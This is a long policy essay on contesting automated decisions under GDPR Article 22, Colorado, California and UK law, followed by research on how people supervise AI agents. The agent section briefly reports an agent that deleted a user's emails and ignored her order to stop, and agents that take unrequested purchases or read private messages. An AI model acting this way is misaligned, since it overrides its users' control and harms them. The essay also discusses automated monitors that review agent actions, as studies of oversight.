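- *τ* (tau) is the lender's threshold. Given her data, the correct decision is to approve if *p*(*x*) > *τ*.
- *x̃* is the data the lender has on file, and *p̂* is its model's estimate. The lender actually approves if *p̂*(*x̃*) > *τ*.

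A loan refusal can be wrong in two senses. It is *normatively contestable* if the applicant would have repaid, and *epistemically contestable* if her true data justified approval under the lender's own threshold. Freiesleben and colleagues also describe three types of evidence that can justify a reversal.

The simplest ground for contesting a decision is that the data was wrong. A loan applicant who fell five points short because her income was recorded incorrectly would pass if she proved that she earns 38,000 euros. Since the lender's own model would then approve her, the lender could refuse to change its decision only by questioning that model.

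Predictive multiplicity means that equally good models disagree about a person. Developers make many arbitrary choices when they train a model, so they could easily have ended up with a different one that was just as accurate overall. Suppose a lender trains ten such models, and six refuse an applicant while four approve her. Six are wrong if she should be approved and four are wrong if she should be refused, so a model picked at random has at least a 40% chance of getting her case wrong. The models' disagreement is a good reason for a person to review the application, but it doesn't show which answer is right, so I would not expect a lender to reverse a refusal on this ground alone.

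The last type is evidence the model never considered. The applicant might show that she missed a payment because she was in hospital. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that, with ideal predictions, using more information never increases the expected number of wrong decisions. In practice, a lender has no model that includes hospital stays, so the applicant has to persuade a person that her hospital stay matters.

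They also prove that counterfactual explanations and two other popular methods can show, at most, that the model makes a mistake about someone similar. Since most models make some mistakes, this isn't enough to overturn a particular decision. They conclude that people should be able to see their data, learn how much comparable models disagree, try a limited number of alternative inputs and submit further evidence. They say the GDPR arguably gives people rights to all of this already, although no court has ruled that it does.

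This account doesn't help someone who objects to the lender's standards. A threshold can be too strict, and a model can make accurate predictions from data that reflects past discrimination. Freiesleben and colleagues accept that people may also contest decisions on ethical grounds, but leave those grounds out of their definitions. They also assume that both sides want the right answer, an assumption that no longer held in Robodebt once the government knew about the tribunal's rulings.

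*Explainable AI Systems Must Be Contestable* (Moreira, Palatkina and colleagues, 2025) defines contestability more broadly, as people's ability to challenge a system's results or influence its future decisions. This includes correcting the system itself, which a definition limited to single decisions misses. The paper scores contestability from 0 to 1, using a questionnaire about eight properties, including how easy it is to complain and whether the system changes in response. But organisations fill in the questionnaire about themselves, and one version of the formula gives higher scores to systems in which challenges often succeed. The insurer Centene reversed 95.5% of appealed denials in 2024, so it would do very well by that measure, even though it also had one of the highest denial rates.

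### Colorado's right to reconsideration

Colorado's new law, Senate Bill 26-189, covers most of the steps of an appeal. The governor signed it in May 2026 (Colorado Attorney General, *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*), and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. It replaces a 2024 law that never came into force (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). It applies to decisions about jobs, housing, loans, insurance, health care, education and public benefits. Unlike Article 22, it also covers tools that only assist a human, if they materially influence the decision.

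Under Colorado law, a deployer must explain the system's role in plain language within 30 days after an adverse decision, according to the General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology*. The person can then ask for their data, correct factual errors, and request a human review and reconsideration. The deployer has to offer the review only as far as it is "commercially reasonable". The law firm Lowenstein Sandler notes that people can't sue under the law because only the attorney general can enforce it.

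The details depend on rules that were still in draft in October 2026. The Colorado Department of Law published the first draft, *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), in August. It would require a trained reviewer who did not make the original decision and, where feasible, does not work under the person who did. Managers could not steer or punish the reviewer, and automated decision systems could not assist with the review. The deployer would have to suspend the decision during the review "where possible", finish within 45 days, and give reasons specific to the evidence.

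The draft also deals with the problem that made Robodebt so hard to contest. If a deployer got someone's data from elsewhere and has no documents to support it, the person only has to say that the data is wrong. A deployer that says a review would be commercially unreasonable has to prove it. If a decision severely and irreversibly denies someone a basic need, the draft presumes that a review is reasonable.

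One of its examples is a tenant whose landlord declines to renew a lease because of recorded rule violations. The record omits that an investigation cleared the tenant of some of them. Running the software again would produce the same answer, so the reviewer has to consider the tenant's evidence. In another example, a shop refuses someone a credit card, and the reviewer may simply confirm that the system worked properly and the credit score was too low. This saves effort on a minor decision, but it would not help an applicant with a good explanation for the low score.

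The department's revised draft of 6 October presumes that a system influenced a decision if the decision-maker saw its output and reached the same result. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) argued on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, that this confuses correlation with causation, since a careful reviewer will often agree with an accurate tool. That is true, but the deployer can rebut the presumption with evidence of an independent review. Without the presumption, a rejected applicant would have to prove that the output influenced the reviewer.

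The Chamber also objected to giving people their scores and to naming every source of data, and wanted at least another year to comply. The attorney general has said only that enforcement will focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adapt. Consumer groups led by EPIC, a US privacy organisation, asked for stronger rules.

Under the revised draft, a person can see a score but can't have it corrected, so they can only challenge the data behind it or how the deployer used it. Specific reasons are therefore important. Contestability's *Making review rights usable*, a comment on the draft by the graduate student Kerry Thornhill, gives the example of a job applicant who learns that an employer considered "employment information", which gives her nothing to check. If the employer says it recorded four months of relevant experience and required twelve, she can check whether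 it left out eight months of relevant work.

### Does the chance to appeal make decisions seem fairer?

Experimental results are mixed on whether being able to appeal makes a decision seem fairer. Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios (2020) showed people a social media suspension and offered some of them different ways to appeal. None of the designs made people see the decision as fairer or feel more in control than having no appeal. Many participants used their appeals to object to automated moderation in general or to complain that the platform was inconsistent, problems that reviewing one decision would not fix.

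In a study of loan decisions with 267 participants, Yurrita and colleagues (2023) found that people thought the process was fairer if the applicant could contest the result. Telling participants that a human oversaw the system had no detectable effect. The fairness result may differ from the earlier study's because people have reasons to expect a bank to take an appeal seriously, while many don't expect that of a social media company.

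The type of review matters too. Lyons and colleagues (2022) asked people to choose between review processes for algorithmic decisions. Participants preferred a human reviewer, a chance to take part and a quick result. Some said a fair process was one likely to give them the outcome they wanted, so the responses do not measure fairness alone.

People can also feel better about a process when they are given a say that cannot change the outcome. Lind, Kanfer and Earley (1990) set work targets for 179 students. Some could give their opinion before the experimenter set the target, some only afterwards, when it could no longer make a difference, and some not at all. Those who spoke beforehand thought the process was fairest, but those who spoke afterwards still rated it as fairer than those who never spoke did. A deployer could therefore improve its satisfaction scores with an appeal form that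 nobody acts on.

Most experiments on real outcomes test the effect of helping people with a challenge, because researchers can rarely give some people a right to appeal and deny it to others. Greiner and Pattanayak (2012) randomly offered free legal representation to people appealing over unemployment benefits in Massachusetts. About three quarters won whether or not they received the offer, and the offer delayed their cases. In a similar study of 129 eviction cases, Greiner, Pattanayak and Hennessy (2013) found that about two thirds of tenants who were offered full representation kept their homes, compared with about one third of the others. Lawyers may have added little in the unemployment appeals because the judges there question both sides themselves. In the eviction court, tenants without a lawyer had to find and argue their own defence.

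## Opting out and asking for a human

An opt-out can spare people an automated decision, while an appeal only helps those who have already received a bad one and are willing to fight it. Most people do nothing when a company offers them this kind of choice, so the biggest difference between opt-out laws is how they treat people who do nothing.

### Four legal designs

Suppose a woman applies online for a loan, and the lender's software refuses anyone with a low score. She doesn't read the privacy notice or contact anybody.

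| Design | Example | What happens if she does nothing | What she could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban with exceptions | Article 22 of the GDPR, as EU regulators read it | A human decides, unless an exception applies | If the lender relies on the contract exception, ask for a human afterwards |
| Right she must invoke | UK Data Protection Act 1998 | Software decides | Object in advance, or soon after the decision |
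| Permission with safeguards afterwards | UK Articles 22A to 22D | Software decides | Ask for a human afterwards |
| Opt-out after notice | California's rules | Software decides | Opt out in advance, or appeal if the lender offers that instead |

EU regulators read Article 22 as a ban on certain decisions, and so did the CJEU in OQ's case, although the article's phrase "right not to be subject to" sounds like something people have to claim. If they had read it as a right that people must invoke, Uber would have broken the rule only for drivers who objected before its software blocked them, and few drivers would have known to object.

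The ban protects the loan applicant only if no exception applies. Doing nothing doesn't count as explicit consent, so the lender would probably argue that automation is necessary for its loan contracts. If that argument succeeds, the lender may let the software refuse her, and she has to ask for a human, much as she would under the weaker designs.

The UK's Data Protection Act 1998 let a person forbid an organisation in writing to make significant decisions about her by automated means alone. Few people would think of writing to a lender in advance to object to its software. If a person hadn't written, the organisation had to tell her about the automated decision, and she then had 21 days to ask for a new decision. A lender could avoid these duties by giving applicants another safeguard, such as a chance to put their case.

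### Articles 22A to 22D in the UK

The UK kept the EU's version of Article 22 after Brexit, then replaced it with Articles 22A to 22D on 5 February 2026, according to Rijo. A deployer no longer needs one of the three exceptions for most significant automated decisions. It has to tell people about the decisions and let them give their side, contest the result and get a human to step in.

Stricter rules remain for decisions based even partly on sensitive data. The deployer needs either the person's explicit consent, or both a substantial public interest and a contract or law that calls for the decision. If the housing benefit claimant's disability affects how much she receives, the council has to meet this test before it lets software refuse her. A claimant with no health data in her file has less protection, even though she could also lose her flat if she loses the benefit.

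Article 22D also lets a government minister specify, by regulation, what does or doesn't count as meaningful human involvement. The minister could rule out 1.2-second reviews or approve a weak form of review.

People may not realise that the law has changed. The UK data protection regulator's page for the public, ICO's *Your rights relating to decisions being made about you without human involvement*, has described the old right to refuse automated decisions beneath a banner saying the new law is in force. According to the page, organisations have a month to answer such a request, or up to three in some cases, which is a long time for somebody who needs a loan or a job.

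### California's opt-out and its exemptions

California's privacy regulator finalised its rules on automated decision-making technology in July 2025, and businesses have to follow them from 1 January 2027. The rules cover decisions about loans, housing, education, work and health care, but only when they are made by businesses that fall under the state's consumer privacy law, which doesn't apply to government agencies.

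A business has to notify people before it uses the technology on them. The notice must explain what the technology does, how to opt out, and how the business will make decisions about people who do. The business must offer at least two ways to opt out and may not retaliate. If somebody opts out after processing has begun, the business must stop within 15 business days.

In California, a business doesn't have to offer the opt-out if it lets people appeal to a human reviewer. The reviewer must know how to interpret the system's output, consider what the person sends in, and have the authority to change the decision. When a business uses this exemption, California's approach is close to the UK's, in which software makes the decision first and the person can ask for a human afterwards.

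Another exemption covers hiring and admissions, and a further one covers the allocation of work and pay. Each applies if the business uses the technology solely for those purposes, and the technology works as intended and doesn't unlawfully discriminate. A job applicant may therefore be unable to opt out or appeal under these rules, and has little means of checking whether the technology works.

The rules also cover only technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. They do not apply if a properly informed employee with authority analyses the tool's output alongside other relevant information. A lender could therefore respond to an opt-out by passing the same score to such an employee. The applicant would get a human decision, but the score could still determine it, because reviewers often follow a system's advice.

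### The proposal to rewrite Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed reversing the wording of Article 22, so that it would say a decision "may be based solely on automated processing" if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's consent. The new text would also let a company treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a human could make the decision.

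*Beyond Simplification*, a paper by EDRi, a network of European digital rights groups, objects to both changes. The first would turn a ban with exceptions into a permission with conditions. The second would make the necessity test circular, because a company could build its service around software and then use that design as proof that the software was necessary. A lender that had dismissed all its loan officers, for example, could easily show that it needed software to make lending decisions.

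The circularity is a serious problem, but so is the strict test EDRi defends, which requires automation to be indispensable. A human could in principle decide almost any loan application, so under a very strict test the contract exception would cover almost nothing. EU regulators were more practical in their 2018 guidelines, which accepted that an employer with tens of thousands of applications might need software to produce a shortlist. A better amendment would base the exception on whether the company could offer a human decision at a reasonable cost and without a long delay.

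The member states' governments, negotiating through the Council of the EU, have moved back towards the existing text. Their first compromise dropped the change to Article 22, according to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* (2026). The Council's April note, *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), describes a second version that kept the ban but added an explanation to the preamble. Under that explanation, a company relying on the contract exception would not have to show that only software could make the decision. The Council's June draft, *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), kept the explanation.

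The governments agreed their position on 21 October 2026. The late changes described in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (Rijo, 2026) concerned trade secrets and a report on burdens for small companies, so the June approach to Article 22 probably survived. That approach would keep the ban but make it easier to use the contract exception, which matters most for loans, insurance and jobs. Businesses wanted more, and *Rådet backar från förenkling av GDPR-regler*, from the Swedish employers' confederation Svenskt Näringsliv, objects to the governments' retreat on the GDPR in general.

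Parliament has no position yet, and its members have tabled more than 1,000 amendments to the bill. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, reports that Parliament should settle its position in February. The two sides must then negotiate a final text, and the present Article 22 applies until they do.

### What an opt-out needs in order to work

People need to be told that they can opt out or ask for a human while they still have that choice. The application form is a better place to tell them than a privacy policy, which comes too early for most people to care, or a refusal letter, which comes when they can only appeal. The form is especially useful if it also says how long each option takes.

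Since July 2023, New York City has required employers to notify candidates at least ten business days before using an automated hiring tool and to explain how to request an alternative process. Under the city's rules, however, employers don't have to provide an alternative. Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators check 391 employers for the public disclosures the law requires, and found only 13 notices. Employers have a lot of discretion over whether their tools fall under the law, so the missing notices don't prove that the others broke it, and candidates have no way to tell whether they did.

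The human route also has to be about as good as the automated one. Someone who opts out of a lender's software should be able to get the same loans on the same terms without waiting much longer. ID.me, a company that verified identities for US unemployment offices, sent people who failed its automated check to a video call with an employee. A congressional inquiry reported in 2022 that average waits had at times exceeded four hours in 14 states. An applicant with young children or an hourly job may not be able to wait that long.

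Some laws let job applicants refuse to be assessed by AI but allow the employer to reject them if they do. Since 2020, Illinois has required employers to get an applicant's consent before using AI to analyse a video interview. The law doesn't require employers to offer another kind of interview to those who refuse, so an applicant who wants the job has little choice.

A less visible penalty is suspicion. John, Barasz and Norton (2016) ran seven experiments on how people judge someone who withholds personal information, and found that observers tended to have less trust in people who declined to answer a question than in people who admitted to something unflattering. The experiments didn't involve opting out of an algorithm, but a loan officer might well assume that an applicant who avoids the software has something to hide. A lender could reduce this risk by mixing opt-outs with a random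 sample of ordinary applications and not telling staff which are which. The sample would also help the lender check the software's accuracy.

### What it would cost

Suppose a lender receives a million applications a year, 2% of applicants opt out, and a human spends 20 minutes on each of their files. That is 20,000 × 20 = 400,000 minutes, or about 6,700 hours. If a full-time employee works 1,600 hours a year and costs 40 euros an hour, the lender needs about four people:

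| Share who opt out | Staff hours | Full-time staff | Cost per application received |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 1,700 | 1 | €0.07 |
| 2% | 6,700 | 4 | €0.27 |
| 10% | 33,300 | 21 | €1.33 |

Even the cost in the last row looks affordable for a loan of several thousand euros, but it might not be for a 10-euro phone contract. The harder problem is that the lender has to guess in advance how many people will opt out. If it hires four people and 10% opt out, the four would need five years to deal with one year's files, and the delay would soon deter people from opting out.

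Appeals use staff time more efficiently than opting out does. If the software refuses 30% of applicants and 5% of those appeal, the lender has 15,000 cases, which take 5,000 hours at 20 minutes each. All of that time goes to people the software refused. If the 20,000 people who opted out were typical applicants, the software would have approved 14,000 of them, and staff would have spent about 4,700 hours on their files.

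This reason supports California's appeal exemption well for loans, but less well where a wrong decision does immediate damage, as an Uber suspension can.

### How many people opt out

The best-known opt-out figures come from airports. Delta introduced face scans for boarding at Atlanta's international terminal in 2018 and reported that less than 2% of about 25,000 passengers a week opted out. The alternative was an ordinary document check, which passengers already knew how to use.

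The other 98% may not have made a considered choice. The US Government Accountability Office reported in 2020 that the border agency's notices about face scans at airports were sometimes missing, incomplete or out of date. Passengers in a boarding queue also have little time to read a sign and may not want to hold others up. The Algorithmic Justice League, a US campaign group, later collected several hundred accounts of face scans at airport security. Some travellers described hostility when they refused. The travellers chose to write in, so their accounts can't show how common such treatment is.

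Publicity can quickly increase the number of people who opt out. In June 2021, more than a million patients in England opted out of sharing their health records for research and planning, after news coverage of a plan to collect data from family doctors. Only about one patient in twenty had opted out by that autumn, however. These patients were opting out of data sharing, not automated decisions, but the surge suggests that low opt-out rates partly reflect how few people know they have a choice.

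Low uptake is therefore weak evidence that people are content with automation. It is better evidence that an opt-out can't be the main protection for most people, because the 98% who don't opt out get the software's decision.

### When people prefer a human

People say they want humans far more often than they opt out. In a December 2022 Pew Research Center survey of 11,004 US adults, two thirds said they wouldn't want to apply to an employer that used AI to help make hiring decisions, and 71% opposed letting AI make the final decision. But 47% thought AI would be better than humans at treating all applicants the same way, while 15% thought it would be worse, so many respondents evidently cared about something other than consistency.

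Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2019) found a similar reluctance when people had a real choice to make. They offered more than 200 business students a free stress assessment. About 40% signed up when a doctor would make the diagnosis, against 26% when a computer would, although the researchers described both as equally accurate. Further experiments suggested that people were reluctant because they expected a computer to overlook what was unusual about them. The housing benefit claimant with the outdated tax record would have good reason to worry about that.

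Other studies suggest that people do not always prefer a human decision-maker. Araujo and colleagues (2020) gave 958 people in the Netherlands short descriptions of decisions in health, justice and the media, made by either AI or human experts. Participants often rated the AI as highly as the experts, and sometimes higher when the decision had serious consequences. However, the decisions were hypothetical, and participants may have imagined an AI much better than a typical credit-scoring system.

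The reasons people give also matter. An applicant who expects a loan officer to be prejudiced may prefer software, and one with an unusual work history may prefer the loan officer. Letting them choose serves both better than requiring a human decision for everyone, provided each can learn enough about the two options to choose sensibly.

### Huq's case against a general right to a human decision

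Strong preferences don't by themselves create a right. In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), the legal scholar Aziz Huq considered four possible grounds for such a right and argued that nobody had found a convincing general basis for it. He was writing mainly about state decisions, such as those on bail and welfare.

Huq considered four arguments for a general right to a human decision and didn't think any of them justified one. The first is accuracy, but a well-designed system may make fewer mistakes across a whole population than officials do, so the right could leave people worse off. The second is that people have an interest in taking part and hearing reasons. Officials often allow little participation and give poor reasons, while a designer can build participation and good reasons into an automated process. The third is that machines treat people as members of groups, but humans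 generalise too, often without admitting it. The fourth is harm to people other than the person decided about, but letting that person choose a human is an awkward way to deal with harm to others.

He instead proposed a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", which courts could enforce and which would take account of due process, privacy and equality. In the narrow statistical sense, a model is calibrated if the probabilities it predicts match how often the events happen. For example, about 10% of the borrowers it gives a 10% risk of default should default.

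Calibration in this sense isn't enough. If 100 of 1,000 borrowers default, a model that assigns all 1,000 a 10% risk is perfectly calibrated, but it doesn't distinguish the borrowers who will repay from those who won't. Huq's broader standard would presumably rule that model out. A much better model could still be wrong about someone whose circumstances are missing from its data. Cen and Raghavan (2023) argue for a right to be an exception to a data-driven rule. They say a decision-maker should ask whether the rule fits the particular person, and needs to be more certain of the answer when the decision could do more harm. Meeting that standard doesn't always require a human.

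Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019) had already made an argument that doesn't depend on accuracy. They held that in a democracy, those who judge others should be people who could one day face judgment themselves. A machine can't be in that position. The argument is persuasive for a criminal trial but weaker for a loan application, where the applicant mainly wants the lender to get the facts right.

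Experiments by Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022) give Huq some support. Participants generally saw a human judge as fairer than an AI judge. But when the AI judge gave the parties a hearing and the human judge didn't, they rated the two about equally fair. Much of what people want from a human may therefore be the chance to be heard.

Huq's alternative is also hard for an individual to use. The housing benefit claimant can't test whether the council's system is well calibrated, and a court case about it could take years, but she can ring a caseworker and send a payslip. Huq is probably right that people shouldn't have a right to a human for every decision, since this would protect some people from good decisions as well as bad ones. But there is still a strong case for letting people reach a human when the software can't process what they need to say.

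### Laws on reaching a person

Spain passed a customer service law in December 2025 that bars companies from relying only on answering machines or similar automated systems, and entitles customers to speak to a person if they ask. It covers large companies and providers of basic services such as energy and telecoms. They must answer 95% of calls within three minutes on average, and have until late December 2026 to adapt.

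The EU has added similar rights in finance. Since June 2026, people buying financial services at a distance have had a right to human help before they sign if the seller uses online tools such as chatbots. Under the revised Consumer Credit Directive, which has applied since 20 November 2026, an applicant whose credit check involves automated processing can ask a human to explain the assessment, listen to her side, and review both the assessment and the decision. Unlike Article 22, the directive covers checks that are only partly automated, so a lender can't avoid it by having an employee sign the refusal.

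The Spanish law mainly gives customers access to a human employee. A customer may reach one in three minutes and find that the employee can read out the refusal but cannot change it. Under the credit directive, an applicant can at least insist that the lender review the decision.

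## How people supervise agents that act for them

Someone who sends an AI agent to book a trip or repair a program normally bears the loss if it buys the wrong ticket or deletes the wrong folder, although other people can be harmed too. Because the user is usually the person affected, a right of appeal helps little. It matters much more whether the user notices what the agent is doing in time to change it.

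### Ways of staying in control

The most obvious method is for the user to approve each action. The agent shows a prompt and waits for approval before it sends an email or deletes a file. This lets the user veto any action, but an agent can produce hundreds of prompts in a session.

A user can instead let the agent work and interrupt when something looks wrong. This takes less effort, but it only helps if the user is watching, and it can't bring back an email that has already gone out.

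Limits set in advance work without anyone watching, as long as the agent can't break them. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes how a safety researcher told an agent to confirm before acting, but it began deleting messages from her inbox and didn't stop when she told it to. If she had given the agent permission to read her email but not to delete it, the messages would have been safe even if it ignored her instruction.

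Finally, the agent can stop and ask the user, for instance when a request is ambiguous. This takes little of the user's attention, but it depends on the agent recognising that it needs help.

Most people combine several methods of supervision. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced software developers, 12 of them at Microsoft. The developers set limits before starting, planned the work with the agent, watched it and reviewed the result. They aimed for efficient rather than perfect oversight, and some assumed that code was correct if it passed tests.

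### What changes with experience

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) is the largest study of how people supervise agents. It covers sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent, and a separate sample of almost a million actions by agents that customers built on Anthropic's models.

Claude Code asked users to approve each action by default, but they could switch to automatic approval. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and people with 750 sessions used it in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. Users with about ten sessions stopped it in 5% of turns (a turn is one stretch of work by the agent), compared with about 9% for more experienced users.

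Anthropic concludes that experienced users replace approval with monitoring. That is plausible, but the figures are averages for groups of users, so they could also reflect a mix of some users who approve everything without looking and others who check every step and often interrupt. Experienced users may also interrupt more because they take on harder tasks, which need more correction.

Not every interruption is a form of oversight. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction, which accounted for 32% of interruptions. But in 17% of cases the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user already had enough help to continue alone.

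As tasks became more complex, the agent stopped to ask for clarification more often, and it did so more often than users interrupted it. It asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. It stopped most often to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), and only 11% of stops were to get approval for an action.

Frequent questions are a good sign only if they come at the right moments, and the study could not measure whether they did. Well-timed questions can save the user work. In a smaller experiment reported in *When Should Users Check?* (2025), 48 people supervised agents on long tasks. Checking at points along the way took about 14% less time than checking only at the end, and 81% of participants preferred it.

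### How rare are irreversible actions?

Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of actions were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. This figure comes from the sample of customers' agents, not from Claude Code. It is reassuring about a typical action but less so about a typical task, because agents take many actions. If irreversible actions were spread evenly, the chance that a task with 100 actions included at least one would be:

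1 − 0.992¹⁰⁰ ≈ 55%

They are probably concentrated in certain kinds of work, so many long tasks will include none and some will include several. The average therefore offers little reassurance to users of agents that send messages or make payments.

The study has other limits. It covers one provider, and almost half the actions in the customer sample were software engineering, which is also overwhelmingly what Claude Code is used for. Programmers can run code to see whether it works, whereas someone whose agent fills in a tax return may not discover a mistake for a year. The company's own model classified the actions, and it could not always distinguish real work from tests. It also sometimes detected human involvement where there was none, so the finding that 73% of actions had some human involvement is best read as a maximum.

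### How much do approval prompts catch?

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that users accepted 97% of approval prompts. Like a low override rate, this figure means little on its own, because most prompts concern harmless commands.

The company's experiment is more informative. Through a research firm, the company hired 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Nothing harmful ran if the tester approved it. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. An automatic check, in which a model reviews each action before it runs, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

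The published figures are enough to work out how often the two agreed:

| | Check blocked the command | Check allowed the command |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

The check missed 116 commands, and testers refused only six of those. Using both would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%. A person who clicks through every prompt therefore adds little to an automatic check. Someone who saw only the few doubtful cases might do better, but the experiment didn't test that.

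Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Some of this decline may be because the testers who reached 50 prompts were those who had clicked quickly from the start. But it also fits what researchers call approval fatigue, in which people stop paying attention to what they approve.

It is uncertain how far the 13.6% applies to ordinary users. The testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose, so they may have been more careless than ordinary users, but they also knew they were being evaluated, which could have made them more careful. The company that ran the test also sells the automatic check. Even so, the gap is so large that neither the testers' situation nor the company's commercial interest is likely to fully explain it.

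### Why people stop reading

Fatigue is only part of the explanation, because many prompts are hard to judge even when the user reads them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of problems involving agents and users' files. In 80 of them the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative, typically because it showed a command but not its effect on the files. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) similarly criticises prompts that read only "Allow this action?", which leave the user to guess.

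Developers who carefully review the code their agents write are not much more careful when approving the agents' actions. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the rest. That difference is small enough to be due to chance.

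Knowing about the risks didn't seem to make developers more careful either. Of those who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% said they often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how much and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users may both hear about more problems and see more approval prompts. The data are self-reported, so the exact percentages deserve less weight than the pattern.

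Developers who inspected a line-by-line comparison of the old and new code were less likely to approve four types of action without scrutiny, including destructive commands and access to secret files. These developers may simply be more careful, but a comparison also gives a reviewer something specific to check.

Supervising agents can be tiring even when the agents save work overall. Half of the developers said both that agents had reduced their workload and that at least five of ten supervision activities, such as tracking changes across files, were very or extremely demanding. These demands could lead people to approve an agent's work without reviewing it carefully.

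### Clicking "approve" and making a choice

The August experiment shows that a click on "approve" is poor evidence that someone has examined the action. The testers had to spot a danger in the middle of other work, which is closer to proofreading than to making a decision, so the experiment can't show how well people choose when they stop to think about what they want an agent to do.

In other figures from Anthropic, users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval but only 3% of individual actions, which suggests that the type of question matters. A plan concerns the user's own goals, and rejecting one is a normal way to steer the work, so these users were probably exercising some judgement. They may still not have read the plans they accepted closely. *Waypoint* (2026) cites a coding system called HULA, where engineers approved 82% of the plans, and warns that approval doesn't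 establish how carefully anyone reviewed a plan.

Anthropic made the automatic check the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans from 14 August. In October it announced the same change for most of its Claude apps. Safe actions now go ahead without a prompt, and when the check blocks something, the agent looks for another way to do the task or asks the user. People can still approve actions themselves, and the company recommends this for high-stakes changes to systems in use.

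In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) agreed that auto mode was better than constant prompts. He noted that the check still missed 11% of the dangerous commands, and he wanted more independent confirmation of the company's security claims.

Making an automatic check the default makes sense for catching destructive commands, such as one that would wipe a database. But because few people change a default, Anthropic's rules, applied by a model, will determine which actions users hear about in most sessions. Users still have to decide matters of preference themselves, such as whether a cheaper hotel is worth a longer walk to the station.

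### Rules that put off the decision

Setting rules in advance might let people make such choices once, with a clear head. Yan tested this with 113 people from outside the software industry, who supervised an agent through a simulated day of emails, travel and shopping. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had requested, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

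One group approved or refused every action. For another group, a model let some actions through and referred the rest to the participants, including all seven unrequested actions. The last group set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information.

| | Approve every action | Automatic review first | Own rules in advance |
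|---|---|---|---|
| Unrequested actions blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Approval prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time spent, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

The people who wrote their own rules blocked the fewest unrequested actions. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed the decision, and then approved two thirds of the unrequested actions the agent asked about. The task didn't require any private information, so "never" would have been an ideal rule for it, but only 10 of 35 people chose "never". All three groups felt about equally in control, so a user's sense of control is a poor measure of what the agent is prevented from doing.

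The group that approved everything did far better than the 13.6% in Anthropic's test. They saw only 18 prompts, written in plain language, and more than a third of the actions were unrequested. Anthropic's testers, by contrast, had to notice one dangerous command among many ordinary ones. The experiment doesn't show which of these differences mattered most.

The approvals may also not all have been mistakes. Someone who never asked for a lounge pass may be pleased to be offered one, and is entitled to accept it. The study measured how well people kept the agent to its original task, not whether they got what they wanted. It was also limited because the money was imaginary and Yan added people to the rules group after random assignment had ended. Still, the results suggest that an "ask me first" rule does little to limit an agent if the user usually agrees.

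### Personal decisions handed to a chat assistant

Many people also ask chat assistants what to do about a partner, an illness or a job. The assistant usually can't act by itself, so the user carries out its advice. The user can still give up some control over the decision by letting the assistant do the thinking.

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for signs of this in 1.5 million conversations on Claude.ai from one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers, including Sharma, worked at Anthropic. They count a person as disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are false, their value judgements aren't really their own, or their actions don't fit their values. They looked for conversations that could have one of these effects:

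- **Distorted beliefs:** the assistant confirms a user's unfounded suspicion that colleagues are spying on them.
- **Distorted value judgements:** the user lets the assistant decide whether a partner is a bad person.
- **Distorted actions:** the assistant writes a break-up message, and the user sends it word for word.

To protect privacy, the researchers had models read the conversations. One model discarded those with little relevance, such as purely technical requests, and another rated the rest on a four-level scale from "none" to "severe". Over 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's, though this is a lenient test on a scale with so few levels.

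Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, 100 million conversations a day would include 76,000 such cases. The other two kinds each appeared in more than one in 10,000 conversations.

Moderate cases were more common, particularly in personal matters. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle and 5% of those on health and wellness had at least a moderate risk of one of the three effects, compared with less than 1% of those on software development. Most of what researchers know about supervision comes from coding agents, so it may not apply well to how people use assistants in their private lives.

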